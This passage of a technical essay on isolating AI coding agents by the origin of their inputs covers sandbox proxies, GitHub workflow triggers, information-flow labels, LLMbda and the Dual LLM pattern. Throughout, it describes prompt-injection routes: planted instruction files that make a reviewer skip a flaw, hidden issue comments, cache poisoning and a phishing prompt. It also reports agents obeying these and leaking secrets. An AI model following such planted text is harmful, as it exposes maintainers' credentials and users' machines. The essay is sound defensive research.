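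Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function that anyone can reach there. By allowing its own API, it had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the API only if they carry the session token Anthropic issued to that machine. This simple provenance check had to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

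More detailed network rules would have solved only part of the problem. Sandlock can restrict web requests by type, domain and path. Such a rule could block all uploads, but it could not distinguish the attacker's uploads from legitimate ones to the same address, because they differ only in which account receives the file. To inspect encrypted requests, Sandlock also needs the sandboxed program to accept a special certificate. Ghosh acknowledges that Tracekit Box does not check what the agent sends to an allowed host, and that some hosts fetch material on a caller's behalf and could pass data on to other destinations.

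The code never left the virtual machine, so a stronger kernel boundary would not have helped. Anthropic found that the widely used components in its products, including the hypervisor and gVisor, had been dependable, while the proxy it had written itself failed.

### Splitting a task into stages

Sandlock can also divide permissions between the parts of a task. Wang and Zheng are concerned with what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak the data if a prompt injection succeeds. If a task needs all three, a single sandbox around the whole task has to allow them all.

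With Sandlock, a developer can instead write the task as a series of stages, each in its own sandbox with its own file and network rules. No stage both reads untrusted content and has network access. Data moves from one stage to the next only through a pipe, a channel that the kernel provides. In Wang and Zheng's example, one command reads a private file and sends the text to a second command, which cannot open the file. An attacker who took over the second command would have only the text it had received.

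Sandlock can also tighten the rules while a command is running, for instance by removing network access once packages are installed. It can hold back a stage's changes to files until the operator decides whether to keep them. Each sandbox starts in a few milliseconds, so extra stages add little delay.

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's limits on files, network access, separate stages and resources with ten small checks, and all ten gave the intended result. The checks confirm that the basic rules work but don't measure how well Sandlock would resist a determined attacker. The developer must also divide the task sensibly, and Sandlock does not detect when a stage has more access than it needs.

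Sandlock also does not control which instructions the data in the pipe carries to the next stage. In the failing-test example, one stage could read the public issue without network access and pass a summary to a second stage, which has network access and installs packages. If the summary contains a recommendation to install the attacker's package, the second stage may still download and run it. To prevent this, the developer would have to restrict what the first stage can pass on, perhaps to a choice among packages the maintainer has already approved.

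## Can code and instructions labelled as the operator's be trusted?

Any scheme that isolates code by origin must first label text and code as they arrive. A harness can't observe who wrote something, so it relies on indirect signs, such as whether a file is in the project's repository, whether a prompt came from the user's keyboard, or which key was used to publish a package. These signs are usually right. But if an attacker can get text in through one of these routes, that text receives the operator's label, and any code it leads to may run in the least isolated tier.

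### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub, which hosts a large share of open-source projects, already runs a scheme of this kind. A project can define workflows, automated jobs that GitHub runs on a temporary machine after an event such as someone opening a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into the project). Outsiders can't edit the project directly, so they prepare their changes in a copy called a fork. Each job receives a token, a temporary password for acting on the repository, and may also receive secrets such as publishing keys.

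GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes two triggers that respond to the same event but give the job different rights. Under `pull_request`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the proposed change. An outsider may have edited that file, so GitHub gives jobs from forks a read-only token and withholds other secrets. Under `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the project's own main branch and gives the job the project's secrets and a token with write access. Projects use this second trigger for chores such as labelling outsiders' pull requests.

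The rule sorts jobs by who wrote the workflow, and it works as long as the maintainers' workflow does not run the outsider's code. Maintainers often break that condition because testing a contribution may require a secret, such as the password for a private package server. The workflow then fetches the outsider's version of the project and runs its tests, so the outsider's code can read every secret the job holds. GitHub says this mistake has been the root cause of several supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises a project to reach its users.

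GitHub tightened the scheme in 2026. In June, it changed its standard checkout step, which copies code onto the job's machine, to refuse a fork's code under `pull_request_target` (GitHub, 2026). The change does not cover workflows that fetch the code by other means or start from other events, such as a comment on an issue. The same month, GitHub (2026) described new rules about who may start workflows, which let a project accept someone's code without letting that person run jobs. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) then announced that public repositories would have to allow the riskier trigger explicitly.

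### Outsiders' files loaded as the operator's instructions

For the riskier trigger, GitHub advises inspecting an outsider's code only as data and never executing it. Ordinary software has a clear distinction between the two. An agent that reviews a pull request also only reads the code, but language models do not firmly separate data from instructions. The contribution can therefore influence which commands the job runs, even if none of the outsider's code runs and the maintainers wrote every line of the workflow.

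For *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) created temporary GitHub repositories, installed workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and sent attacks through pull requests and issues. Most of the workflows were the providers' own published examples, and a search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's. They tried each of eleven attacks five times. The attackers' goals included stealing credentials, getting a reviewer to miss a planted security flaw, and running up the project's bill for the model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the paper rates as high-severity.

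The team used live workflows because the result often depended on the software around the model. They compared the live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task with the results from three simulators. Fourteen combinations succeeded on GitHub. One simulator missed ten of these and the other two missed all fourteen, mainly because none reproduced the credentials and files present on a real job's machine. The live tests also ruled out an attack that had worked all five times from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the job never started because the workflow required information that GitHub leaves out for forks.

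The most serious attacks used instruction files. Projects keep notes for coding agents in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and the harness loads them into the model's context as guidance from the operator. The checkout step in these workflows fetched the project with the outsider's changes already applied, so an outsider could add an instruction file to a pull request and the harness would load it as the operator's before anyone had merged it. In one attack, the pull request contained a security flaw and an instruction file that excluded flaws of that kind from the review. Claude did not report the flaw in its review, though it had reported it in a test without the file.

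Isbarov and colleagues also put the same attack text in the pull request's description, which the workflow gives the model as ordinary input. They tested two attacks on each of seven models. In ten of the fourteen comparisons, the attack worked through the instruction file but not through the description. In the other four, it worked through both. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all four credential, review and information-gathering attacks in pull requests and issues, but followed both attacks in instruction files.

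Two other models, claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4, resisted both instruction-file attacks, so a wrong label does not always lead to a successful attack. The paper does not establish why these models did better, and two attacks per model are too few to show a trend. With only five runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

The difference between the two routes seems more reliable than the individual results. The team reworded two attacks ten ways each and tried them on one Claude model. Every version worked in an instruction file and failed in a description. Both attacks also worked every time through instruction files on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other platforms that host code. But on Hugging Face, one of the attacks also worked every time through the description. The team suspects that the agent there gave both kinds of text the same authority,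 but did not check.

A similar mistake can happen on a developer's own computer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three similar flaws in Claude Code to Anthropic, including the one that let a project's settings file run a startup command. In all three cases, Claude Code processed material from the project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs the project's settings. Anthropic recommends that other developers treat opening a project as cautiously as a request from the internet. Claude Code users still give one answer for the whole folder, so someone who trusts a project's maintainers may also be accepting a setting that an outsider contributed.

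### Filtering by author

A project can check which account submitted a file instead of trusting the file because of its location. Isbarov and colleagues tested a filter that runs the agent only for authors on a trusted list, along with several other defences. They used the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and measured how much useful work each defence prevented with five ordinary review tasks.

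| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 5 | Attacks that still worked, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Keep the checkout step from saving the GitHub token | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 4 | 3 |
| The three defences above together | 4 | 2 |
| Filter by author | 4 | 0 |
| All four together | 3 | 0 |

The author filter stopped all nine attacks but also blocked one ordinary task. Its perfect score is partly due to the choice of attacks, since all nine came from accounts outside the trusted list. The filter does not run the agent for those accounts, so an open-source project would lose automated review for the contributions its maintainers know least about.

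The cheaper combination of three defences still serves outsiders and completed just as many tasks, but it did not stop two attacks. In one, a misleading description changed the agent's judgment of the code. In the other, a very long description made the project pay for extra model use, measured at about $1.11 per pull request. A project could also have a maintainer approve every run, but the agent would be as exposed as before in any run the maintainer approved.

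An author filter also doesn't protect against files the project has already merged. It checks who opened the pull request, but the harness loads instruction files from the whole project. Suppose the outside contributor in the failing-test example had added an instruction file last spring, along with the edit to the build script. When the maintainer opens a pull request today, the filter lets the agent run because the author is trusted, and the harness loads the outsider's file as the operator's guidance.

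Removing every Markdown file would remove that file, but also any genuine guidance in Markdown. The range of files that can carry instructions also keeps growing. Isbarov and colleagues note that agents now load custom commands and tools from other types of file, but did not test these as routes for attack. A project that lists the files to remove has to update its list whenever a provider adds another type.

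Code that a project has already merged can be dangerous too. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in copies of 20 real repositories and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, everyday tasks in them. Across 1,920 runs, they recorded how often a planted secret reached a server standing in for the attacker's.

| What the user asked for | Share of runs in which the secret leaked |
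|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Asking the agent to run the tests was the most dangerous request, and the agent warned the user less often when running tests than when installing or building. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the agent treats test files as part of the project's infrastructure instead of something to inspect. Test runs also had the highest leak rate in smaller trials with other agents and models, including Claude Code. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions increased warnings but did not clearly reduce leaks, often because the agent gave the warning after the code had run.

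These percentages show a problem with trusting everything in a repository. Such a scheme would run the project's own tests in the loosest tier, and the agent leaked the most secrets when it ran those tests. The percentages don't measure how often real projects contain malicious code, because every project in the experiment contained it.

### When the account or key is genuine

An agent normally gives a prompt from its user more authority than anything else it reads. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee received an email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request for help and included a prompt to paste. The prompt looked like routine setup work, with the theft as one of several steps. Anthropic ran this prompt 25 times, and the attack succeeded 24 times. That result measures how reliably Claude followed the prompt, not how often employees fall for such emails.

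Anthropic's defences inside the model look for actions that depart from what the user wants. Here the user had supplied the instructions, so those defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Qu and colleagues' rule that every action must trace back to an authenticated user's instruction would not have stopped the theft either, because the employee was a genuine user and had submitted the whole prompt.

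Anthropic's staff then shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it, until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The staff added a distinctive string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up. The attacker's words, which had first reached an agent as a user's request, might now reach other agents as a message between colleagues.

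Cline's trouble began with an issue-sorting agent that the project added on 21 December 2025. The agent had a restricted GitHub token and no publishing keys. A separate job, which built a new release every night, held those keys. This was a reasonable division by origin, since outsiders could start the agent but not the nightly release.

However, the two jobs shared a cache, a store of downloaded packages that saves time on later runs. Willison explains that someone who took over the issue-sorting job could tamper with the cache, and the release job would then run the altered files with access to the publishing keys. Those keys could publish Cline's main releases as well as the nightly ones. The release job ran the maintainers' workflow on their schedule, but the files it took from the cache could have come from an attacker.

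Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job that day and began replacing its credentials. On 11 February it told Khan that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the service from which developers install JavaScript packages, and the exposed token still worked.

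According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), an intruder used a compromised npm token to publish the 17 February release of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew the package. Cline says no malicious code went out and its editor extensions were unaffected. The outcome was mild mainly because of what the intruder chose to install. The intruder could have used the same token to publish something much worse, and npm would still have listed it as Cline's.

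How the intruder got the token is less certain than how they used it. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in release jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, but could not confirm that the attack had started with the issue-sorting agent. *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database also describes that route only as reported.

By default, GitHub now lets jobs triggered by `pull_request_target` read the main branch's cache but not write to it, so they cannot plant files for other jobs to run. Cline's agent used a different trigger, the opening of an issue. A project with several jobs therefore has to check what they share, as well as who can start each one.

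### How common hidden instructions are

Most of these cases came from tests, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers try this on real projects. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that GitHub's web pages do not display but agents receive. The sample included every public issue and pull request created in the last four months of that period. The researchers used two language models to find text addressed to AI agents, removed text that came from projects' templates, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

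They confirmed 2,281 cases in 435 repositories, or about 16 per million items:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Cases |
|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 |
| Restricting agents, exposing them or asking them to identify themselves | 345 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 |

Two-thirds of the cases were therefore messages from projects to their own agents. For example, one agent might leave a hidden note claiming a task so that others would skip it. This use was also growing fastest. Its rate among new issues and pull requests rose about fivefold between June and September 2026. A separate search of README files in two million popular repositories found hidden text addressed to AI in 107 of them, including attacks in four.

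Attacks were rare, at about one per 3.3 million items, but 24 of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which suggests that the attackers had studied the workflow. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. The most common goal was to steal secrets. When the researchers replayed the attacks offline, four of the five models followed none, while the fifth, a small, fast model, followed eight. Closing an issue does not delete its text, and 34 of the attacks were still online and unchanged on 10 November.

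The true number of attacks must be higher, because the study counted only hidden text. It left out visible titles, such as the one that exposed Cline, and the instruction files that worked so well in GitInject.

In the replay, removing all hidden comments stopped every attack, but it would also remove the projects' own messages, which are far more common. Nakibly and Babo instead recommend filtering by author, so that an agent receives hidden text from the project's own members and bots but not from outsiders. At least 29 of the 43 attacks came from accounts with no connection to the project, so this filter would have removed them. Eleven others were bait that one account had placed in its own repositories for the agents of anyone who came to work on them. A filter that allows hidden text from a repository's owner would not remove those.

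Checking the author also matters for the projects' own messages, because anyone who can comment can copy their format. Across ten projects, the study found 47 hidden messages that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. An agent or script that acted on such messages without checking the author would act on forged ones too. The researchers did not examine whether the projects' software checks authors, and they found no attack that copied a project's real format.

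Even the posting account may not show who wrote the text. GitHub copies a project's template, including its hidden comments, into new issues and pull requests. Of the 13,141 items that the language models had kept, 60% contained only template text, which a simple author check would have attributed to whoever opened the issue or pull request. Attributing an outsider's text to the project is more dangerous. In one small Discord game, a bot files players' feature requests as GitHub issues for a coding agent to carry out, and one request included a hidden backdoor. An author check would have attributed that request to the game's own bot.

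## How does a label pass from what the agent reads to the code it runs?

Suppose the harness labels everything correctly on arrival, marking the maintainer's request as trusted and a stranger's comment as untrusted. The agent reads both and then writes a script. The script is new, so the harness must derive its label from the labels of what the model had read. Rules for doing this date from the 1970s and are called information-flow control.

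### Combining labels

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave these rules a mathematical form. Each piece of data has a security class, and data can move to a higher class but not to a lower one. The classes form a lattice, which means that any two have a join, the lowest class that is at least as high as both. If secret is higher than public, the join of the two is secret, so a report based on one public document and one secret document is secret.

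In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba addressed the problem of bad data getting into a system. His best-known policy bars a program from reading data less trustworthy than itself or changing data more trustworthy than itself, so a trusted agent couldn't read a public issue. Another policy, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers the program's trust level to match the least trustworthy data it has read. Systems that track labels through agents work in much the same way.

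The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). U is the higher of the two, which looks upside down, but the order shows where data may flow. Trusted data may go into an untrusted result, while untrusted data may not go into a trusted one. With ⊔ as the symbol for a join, the rules are:

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

A single untrusted input therefore makes the whole result untrusted, however little it contributed.

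*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more detailed kind of label, which lists everyone who could have written the data. Joining two of these labels merges their lists, so the label on a build script that an outsider edited would name both the maintainer and the outsider. Secrecy labels can list the people allowed to read the data. Joining two of those keeps only the names on both lists, because a summary of two documents should go only to people allowed to read both.

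Data with a trusted label can still be wrong. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's work, notes that a program can produce bad data without reading any, although it can leak only secrets it has read. A model that has seen only the maintainer's words can write a script that deletes the wrong folder, and the script will still be labeled T.

### Following labels around the agent loop

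Costa's team added labels to an ordinary agent loop, in which the model asks for a tool call, the harness runs it, and the result goes back into the context. The harness handles the labels as follows:

1. It normally labels the user's request and the standing instructions T.
2. Each tool result arrives with a label. The harness adds the result to the context, and the context's new label is the join of its old label and the result's.
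3. The model's next reply gets the label of the whole context.
4. If the reply is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments get that label too.
5. The harness checks these labels against a policy before running the call, and refuses the call if it breaks the policy.
6. If the call runs, its result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and all the data the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have changed gets the same label.

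The loop then continues from the second step. No step lowers the context's label, so once the context is U, it stays U until the session ends. The model doesn't set the labels or run the policy check, so a comment that persuades the model can't bypass them. The labels still depend on the first step being right. If an employee pastes in a prompt from a phishing email, as in Anthropic's exercise, the loop treats the prompt as T.

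Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first covers consequential calls, meaning those whose effects matter enough to protect, such as sending an email. A consequential call may run only if the call itself and every one of its arguments are trusted. If *c* is the label on the call and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the labels on its arguments, the rule is:

*c* ⊔ *a*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *a*ₙ = T

Both parts of the rule are needed. A stranger who persuades the agent to run the maintainer's release script may supply no arguments at all, so only the label on the call would reveal the stranger's influence. In another case, the maintainer might have told the agent to install a package, with the package's name coming from a comment. The call would be trusted but its argument would not. (In the basic loop these labels never differ, because the model writes the call and its arguments in one reply. They can differ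 in designs that keep untrusted text out of the model's context.)

The second policy, on secrecy, lets a call send data only to people allowed to read it. It doesn't stop prompt injection on its own, but it limits what an attacker can gain.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* combines the two kinds of label in a coding assistant example. An attacker opens an issue in a public repository, asking for information from a private one. The agent has access to both repositories, so it could read the private data and post it as a public comment. Microsoft's policy bars an agent from posting publicly if its context is both untrusted and private. An agent that has read only the public repository may still post, even though its context is untrusted. This is more lenient than the rule for consequential calls, because it blocks only the combination that could cause a leak. A policy can also require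 a person to decide, although Claude Code's users approved nearly everything when they had to decide often.

### The failing test, command by command

Suppose the agent in the failing-test example runs the install command from the comment, then writes a second test script and runs the build again. For simplicity, suppose also that every file in the project starts with the label T and that the build downloads nothing.

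| Step | Context before | Label on the call | Context after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer asks for a fix | Empty | No call | T |
| Run the build script | T | T | T |
| Run the model's reproduction script | T | T | T |
| Open the public issue | T | T | U |
| Run the install command from the comment | U | U | U |
| Run a second script the model has written | U | U | U |
| Run the build script again | U | U | U |

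Opening the issue is a trusted call, since the agent decides to do it before reading anything a stranger wrote. The issue's text is untrusted, so reading it makes the context and every later call untrusted. If the policy counts shell commands as consequential, the harness runs the first two commands and refuses the last three. If the harness instead uses labels to choose an isolation tier, it runs the first two in the loose tier and the last three in the tight one.

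The harness handles the install command correctly. It would also catch the maintainer's release script if a comment had recommended running it, whereas a rule based on authorship would not. But the labels no longer match the three classes of code. The reproduction script has the same label as the maintainer's build script, and the second test script has the same label as the attacker's install command. Model-written code is no longer a separate class, because everything the model writes before opening the issue is labeled T and everything it writes afterwards is labeled U.

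Labels that list possible writers would restore only part of the distinction. If the harness counted the model as a writer, the reproduction script's label would list the maintainer and the model, which would separate it from the build script. But the label on every script written after the agent opened the issue would also list all the commenters, so the harness still could not distinguish a script that a comment had shaped from one that the model would have written anyway.

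The labels in a real open-source project could be worse than in this example. Microsoft worked with GitHub on a server that gives agents labelled GitHub data. The server marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. An agent that fetched one of the maintainer's own source files from the public repository would have a U context before it ran anything. Downloading packages during the build could have the same effect, because the build's output would depend on files that strangers wrote. But in a private repository, the server would give even an outside contributor's file a T label.

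GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental feature that works like the basic loop. It keeps one label for the whole context, updates it after each tool result and attaches it to every tool call. So far it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server.

### Why everything becomes untrusted

Over-tainting means labelling data as untrusted when no attacker influenced it. The second run of the build script in the example may well be a case of it.

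The method is sound in the sense that it errs only by marking too much. Any comment in the context could affect any later script, even one that shares no words with it. Because the harness marks everything, it doesn't need to determine how the model used the comment.

Secrecy labels had this problem decades before language models. Some early systems raised a file's classification to match the most secret file the user had open. Looking up a word while writing a secret report would make the dictionary secret too. Over time everything on the system drifted towards the highest level, which kept the files safe but left fewer and fewer people able to use them.

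Costa and colleagues tested how the policy checks affect agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They ran the basic loop with OpenAI's GPT-4o, without any attacks, and counted the tasks it finished with the checks off and on.

| Kind of task | Finished without checks | Finished with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
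| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% |

The travel tasks were unaffected because many of their tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked. In the other three groups, the checks stopped at least half of the work the agent could otherwise do.

Without the checks, 152 attacks succeeded, and with them none did, once the team had removed cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly. But the team had labelled a type of data untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive with a trusted label. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but gives little evidence of how often real labels would be right.

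AgentDojo has no coding tasks, and over-tainting would probably interfere with a coding agent's work even more. Fixing a bug often starts with reading the report, so the context may be U before the agent writes any code. A harness with tiers would then run every subsequent command in the tight tier. If that tier allows everything the task needs, the agent could have used it from the start; otherwise, the task fails soon after the agent reads the report. The loose tier helps only with the few commands run before the agent reads the report, or with tasks that involve no outside text, such as reorganising a private project.

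A harness can reduce over-tainting in two main ways. It can hide untrusted text from the model that makes the decisions, as Costa's team does in its full system, FIDES. It can also try to estimate which parts of the context influenced a reply.

### Influence that leaves no label

The basic loop is cautious, but it can still miss some influence. Suppose the project has a status file that reads "safe to release" and is labelled T. The maintainer asks the agent to read the issue and change the file to "blocked" if the bug is serious. The policy allows this edit from an untrusted context, but the edited file becomes U. The next day, a new session with a clean context reads the file and publishes a release if the file is trusted and says "safe to release".

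If the agent decides that the bug is serious, it edits the file and the release doesn't happen. But if an attacker's comment convinces the agent that the bug is trivial, the agent leaves the file alone. The file still contains "safe to release" and is still labelled T, so the release goes out with the bug. The comment determines the outcome even though the agent copies nothing from it and makes no tool call for the harness to label. This is an implicit flow, in which influence passes through the agent's choice of what to do.

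A system has noninterference if changing untrusted data can never change anything labelled trusted. The status file breaks this rule because the comment determines whether a trusted file contains "safe to release" the next day.

Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which they define for secrets and which covers only the data that tool calls carry. Suppose two sets of stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, contain the same public data but may contain different secrets. The agent runs on *d*₁, and *g* is the combined effect of the tool calls it makes. Explicit secrecy requires *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) to contain the same public data, which means the same calls must have the same public effect whatever the secrets are. The definition does not cover whether the agent would have made different calls on *d*₂.

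The integrity version of explicit secrecy replaces "public" with "trusted" and "secret" with "untrusted". The paper concludes that label tracking can enforce integrity as well, but gives a formal definition only for secrecy. In the attacker's version of the status example, the agent makes no edit, so *g* leaves the file as it was. Applying *g* therefore gives the same file whatever the comment says, and the integrity version holds even though the attacker got what they wanted.

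Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because they consider noninterference too restrictive for an agent. It would in effect forbid any call that might change public data once the agent had made a call that might read secrets. The integrity version would forbid changes to trusted data after the agent had read anything untrusted. That rule would close the gap in the example, because the comment could no longer affect the status file. But the agent could then never block a release because of a bug report, which is the job the maintainer gave it. The team also notes that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data through Android apps, make the same compromise.

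The compromise seems easier to justify for secrecy than for integrity. An outsider who sees which of two calls an agent made learns one yes-or-no fact, and may need many such facts to work out a password. But an attacker may need to influence only one decision to get a faulty release published.

### LLMbda, a language for agents that write code

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a form of noninterference for agents that generate and run code. The proof covers programs in LLMbda, a small language they designed for building agents. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions that researchers use to study how programs behave.

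Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the agent's conversation with the model. Adding a message to the conversation joins the message's label to the conversation's. When the model replies with code, the language runs that code under the conversation's label, and everything the code computes gets at least that label. A script that the model writes after reading the issue can therefore produce only untrusted results, whatever the script contains.

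LLMbda also tracks the choices that determine a value. In the status example, a program would set the new status to "blocked" if the bug is serious and keep the old status otherwise. Because the decision about the bug is untrusted, the new status is untrusted in both cases, and the next day's session would not publish the release.

Choices that affect the conversation itself need a stricter rule. Suppose a program adds a message to a public conversation only if a secret is true. If the secret is false, the conversation stays public even though the missing message reveals the secret. LLMbda prevents this by stopping the program when it tries to add the message. Garby and colleagues found a similar gap in CaMeL, an earlier defence in which a model also writes code. CaMeL updated a variable's label only if the program changed the variable, so a secret could leak through a change that didn't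 happen.

### Separate conversations

So far this is at least as strict as the basic loop. LLMbda makes up for some of the strictness by letting a program divide the agent's conversation. The `fork` command copies the current conversation for one piece of work and discards the copy afterwards, and `clear` empties a conversation.

The agent in the failing-test example could fork its conversation, clear the copy and read the issue there. The fork would return a summary labelled U, while the main conversation stayed T. The main conversation could then produce a test script labelled T, as long as the program didn't show it the summary or use the summary to decide what to ask it. The labels would again distinguish scripts that the issue could have influenced from those it couldn't. Forking doesn't help when the script needs a detail from the issue, such as the input that triggers the bug.

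### What the theorem guarantees

Defining noninterference for a language model is harder than for an ordinary program, because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. They prove that if two runs start with the same trusted data but different untrusted data, and both are certain to finish, every possible trusted result has the same probability in both runs.

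The theorem allows for runs that don't finish, including those that LLMbda stops for breaking a rule. An attacker's text may affect whether a run finishes. The differences between the two runs' probabilities, totaled over every possible trusted result, can be no larger than the sum of the two runs' chances of not finishing. For example, if one run always finishes and the other fails to finish 10% of the time, the differences can total at most 10 percentage points.

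An attacker might learn more by causing many runs to fail and watching which ones did. CaMeL was vulnerable to this because the software that restarted failed runs was outside the part that tracked labels. In LLMbda, the retry program can be written in the language itself, so the theorem covers it too.

The theorem applies to every program in LLMbda, including code that the model writes during a run, and it holds even if the model behaves badly. Garby and colleagues used Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer, to verify both the proof and the program that runs LLMbda agents.

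The guarantee still depends on developers to label each source of data correctly and put checks in every tool that can do harm. The theory also treats all tools and data as part of the LLMbda program, whereas a real coding agent uses compilers, package managers and shells that don't track its labels. A harness could treat each of these as one large tool and label everything it touches, but that would bring back much of the over-tainting.

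### Letting untrusted data count as trusted

Some tasks have to rely on untrusted data. For these, LLMbda has an `endorse` command that relabels a value as trusted. Using it weakens the integrity guarantee, but the paper proves that it can't be used to leak secrets.

Since a model can write code that contains `endorse`, an attacker might try to get the model to endorse the attacker's data. LLMbda prevents this by never giving an endorsed value a more trusted label than the context in which the code runs. Code that the model wrote after reading a stranger's comment runs in an untrusted context, so its endorsements have no effect. Garby and colleagues write that what matters is "the integrity of the running context, not who wrote the code". This protection fails if an earlier endorsement has already made the attacker's text trusted. They suggest marking endorsed values so that a program can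 refuse to endorse them again.

A program can also limit an endorsement to a fixed list of values. In the failing-test example, the maintainer might approve eight packages and let the issue influence which of them the agent installs. An attacker could then choose among the eight but not add a ninth. A choice from *n* values gives the attacker at most log₂ *n* bits of influence, or 3 bits for eight packages. Garby and colleagues have not yet formally proved this limit for their version. The number of bits doesn't measure the harm each choice could do, so one vulnerable package on the list might be enough for an attack.

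To test the language, the team built an agent called Randori and gave it AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With endorsement, Randori completed 36 of 48 attempts using Qwen3.7-plus and 31 of 48 using MiMo-v2.5. Without endorsement, it completed 30 and 26. With so few tasks, differences this small could be due to chance, but some tasks clearly required endorsement because the agent was instructed to act on the contents of a file.

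Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks on the version with endorsement succeeded. Both came from the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The user had told the agent to trust the file, and no label could show that its contents had changed. Turning off endorsement blocks this attack but also stops the agent from paying a genuine bill.

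Like coding agents, Randori uses error messages to fix code that fails. If a message contains untrusted data, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does all the code the model writes afterwards. Randori avoids this by testing its code on made-up data, where every error message is safe to trust, and writing its final program before it sees any real data. A coding agent could test its code the same way on a copy of the project that contained only trusted files. But a bug that appears only with a stranger's package or input would not show up there, and the agent would have to read untrusted output to fix it.

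## Can the model that decides be kept away from untrusted text?

A harness can reduce over-tainting by giving a stranger's comment to a separate model. The model that chooses commands then works from the operator's request alone, and its commands keep their trusted label. This works well for some tasks and badly for others, and fixing bugs is one of the harder cases.

### Two models and a controller

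*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an attacker might have written, but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tool calls and passes work between the models.

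The controller never shows the quarantined model's text to the privileged model. It stores the text in a variable and reveals only the variable's name. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are:

1. The privileged model asks for the email and names a variable for it, `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it there.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
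4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it can't make the assistant delete anything, because the only model that reads the email has no tools. Willison allows one exception to the rule about hiding text, for when the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can then show that model's answer to the privileged model after checking that it is one of those categories.

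Cline's issue-sorting agent could have worked this way. A quarantined model would have read each title and returned a label from a fixed list, and the controller would have applied the label. A malicious title might have caused its issue to be mislabeled, but the model reading it would have had no shell access.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so the prompt that an employee pasted in Anthropic's phishing exercise would have gone straight to the privileged model.

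### A safe plan with a corrupted value

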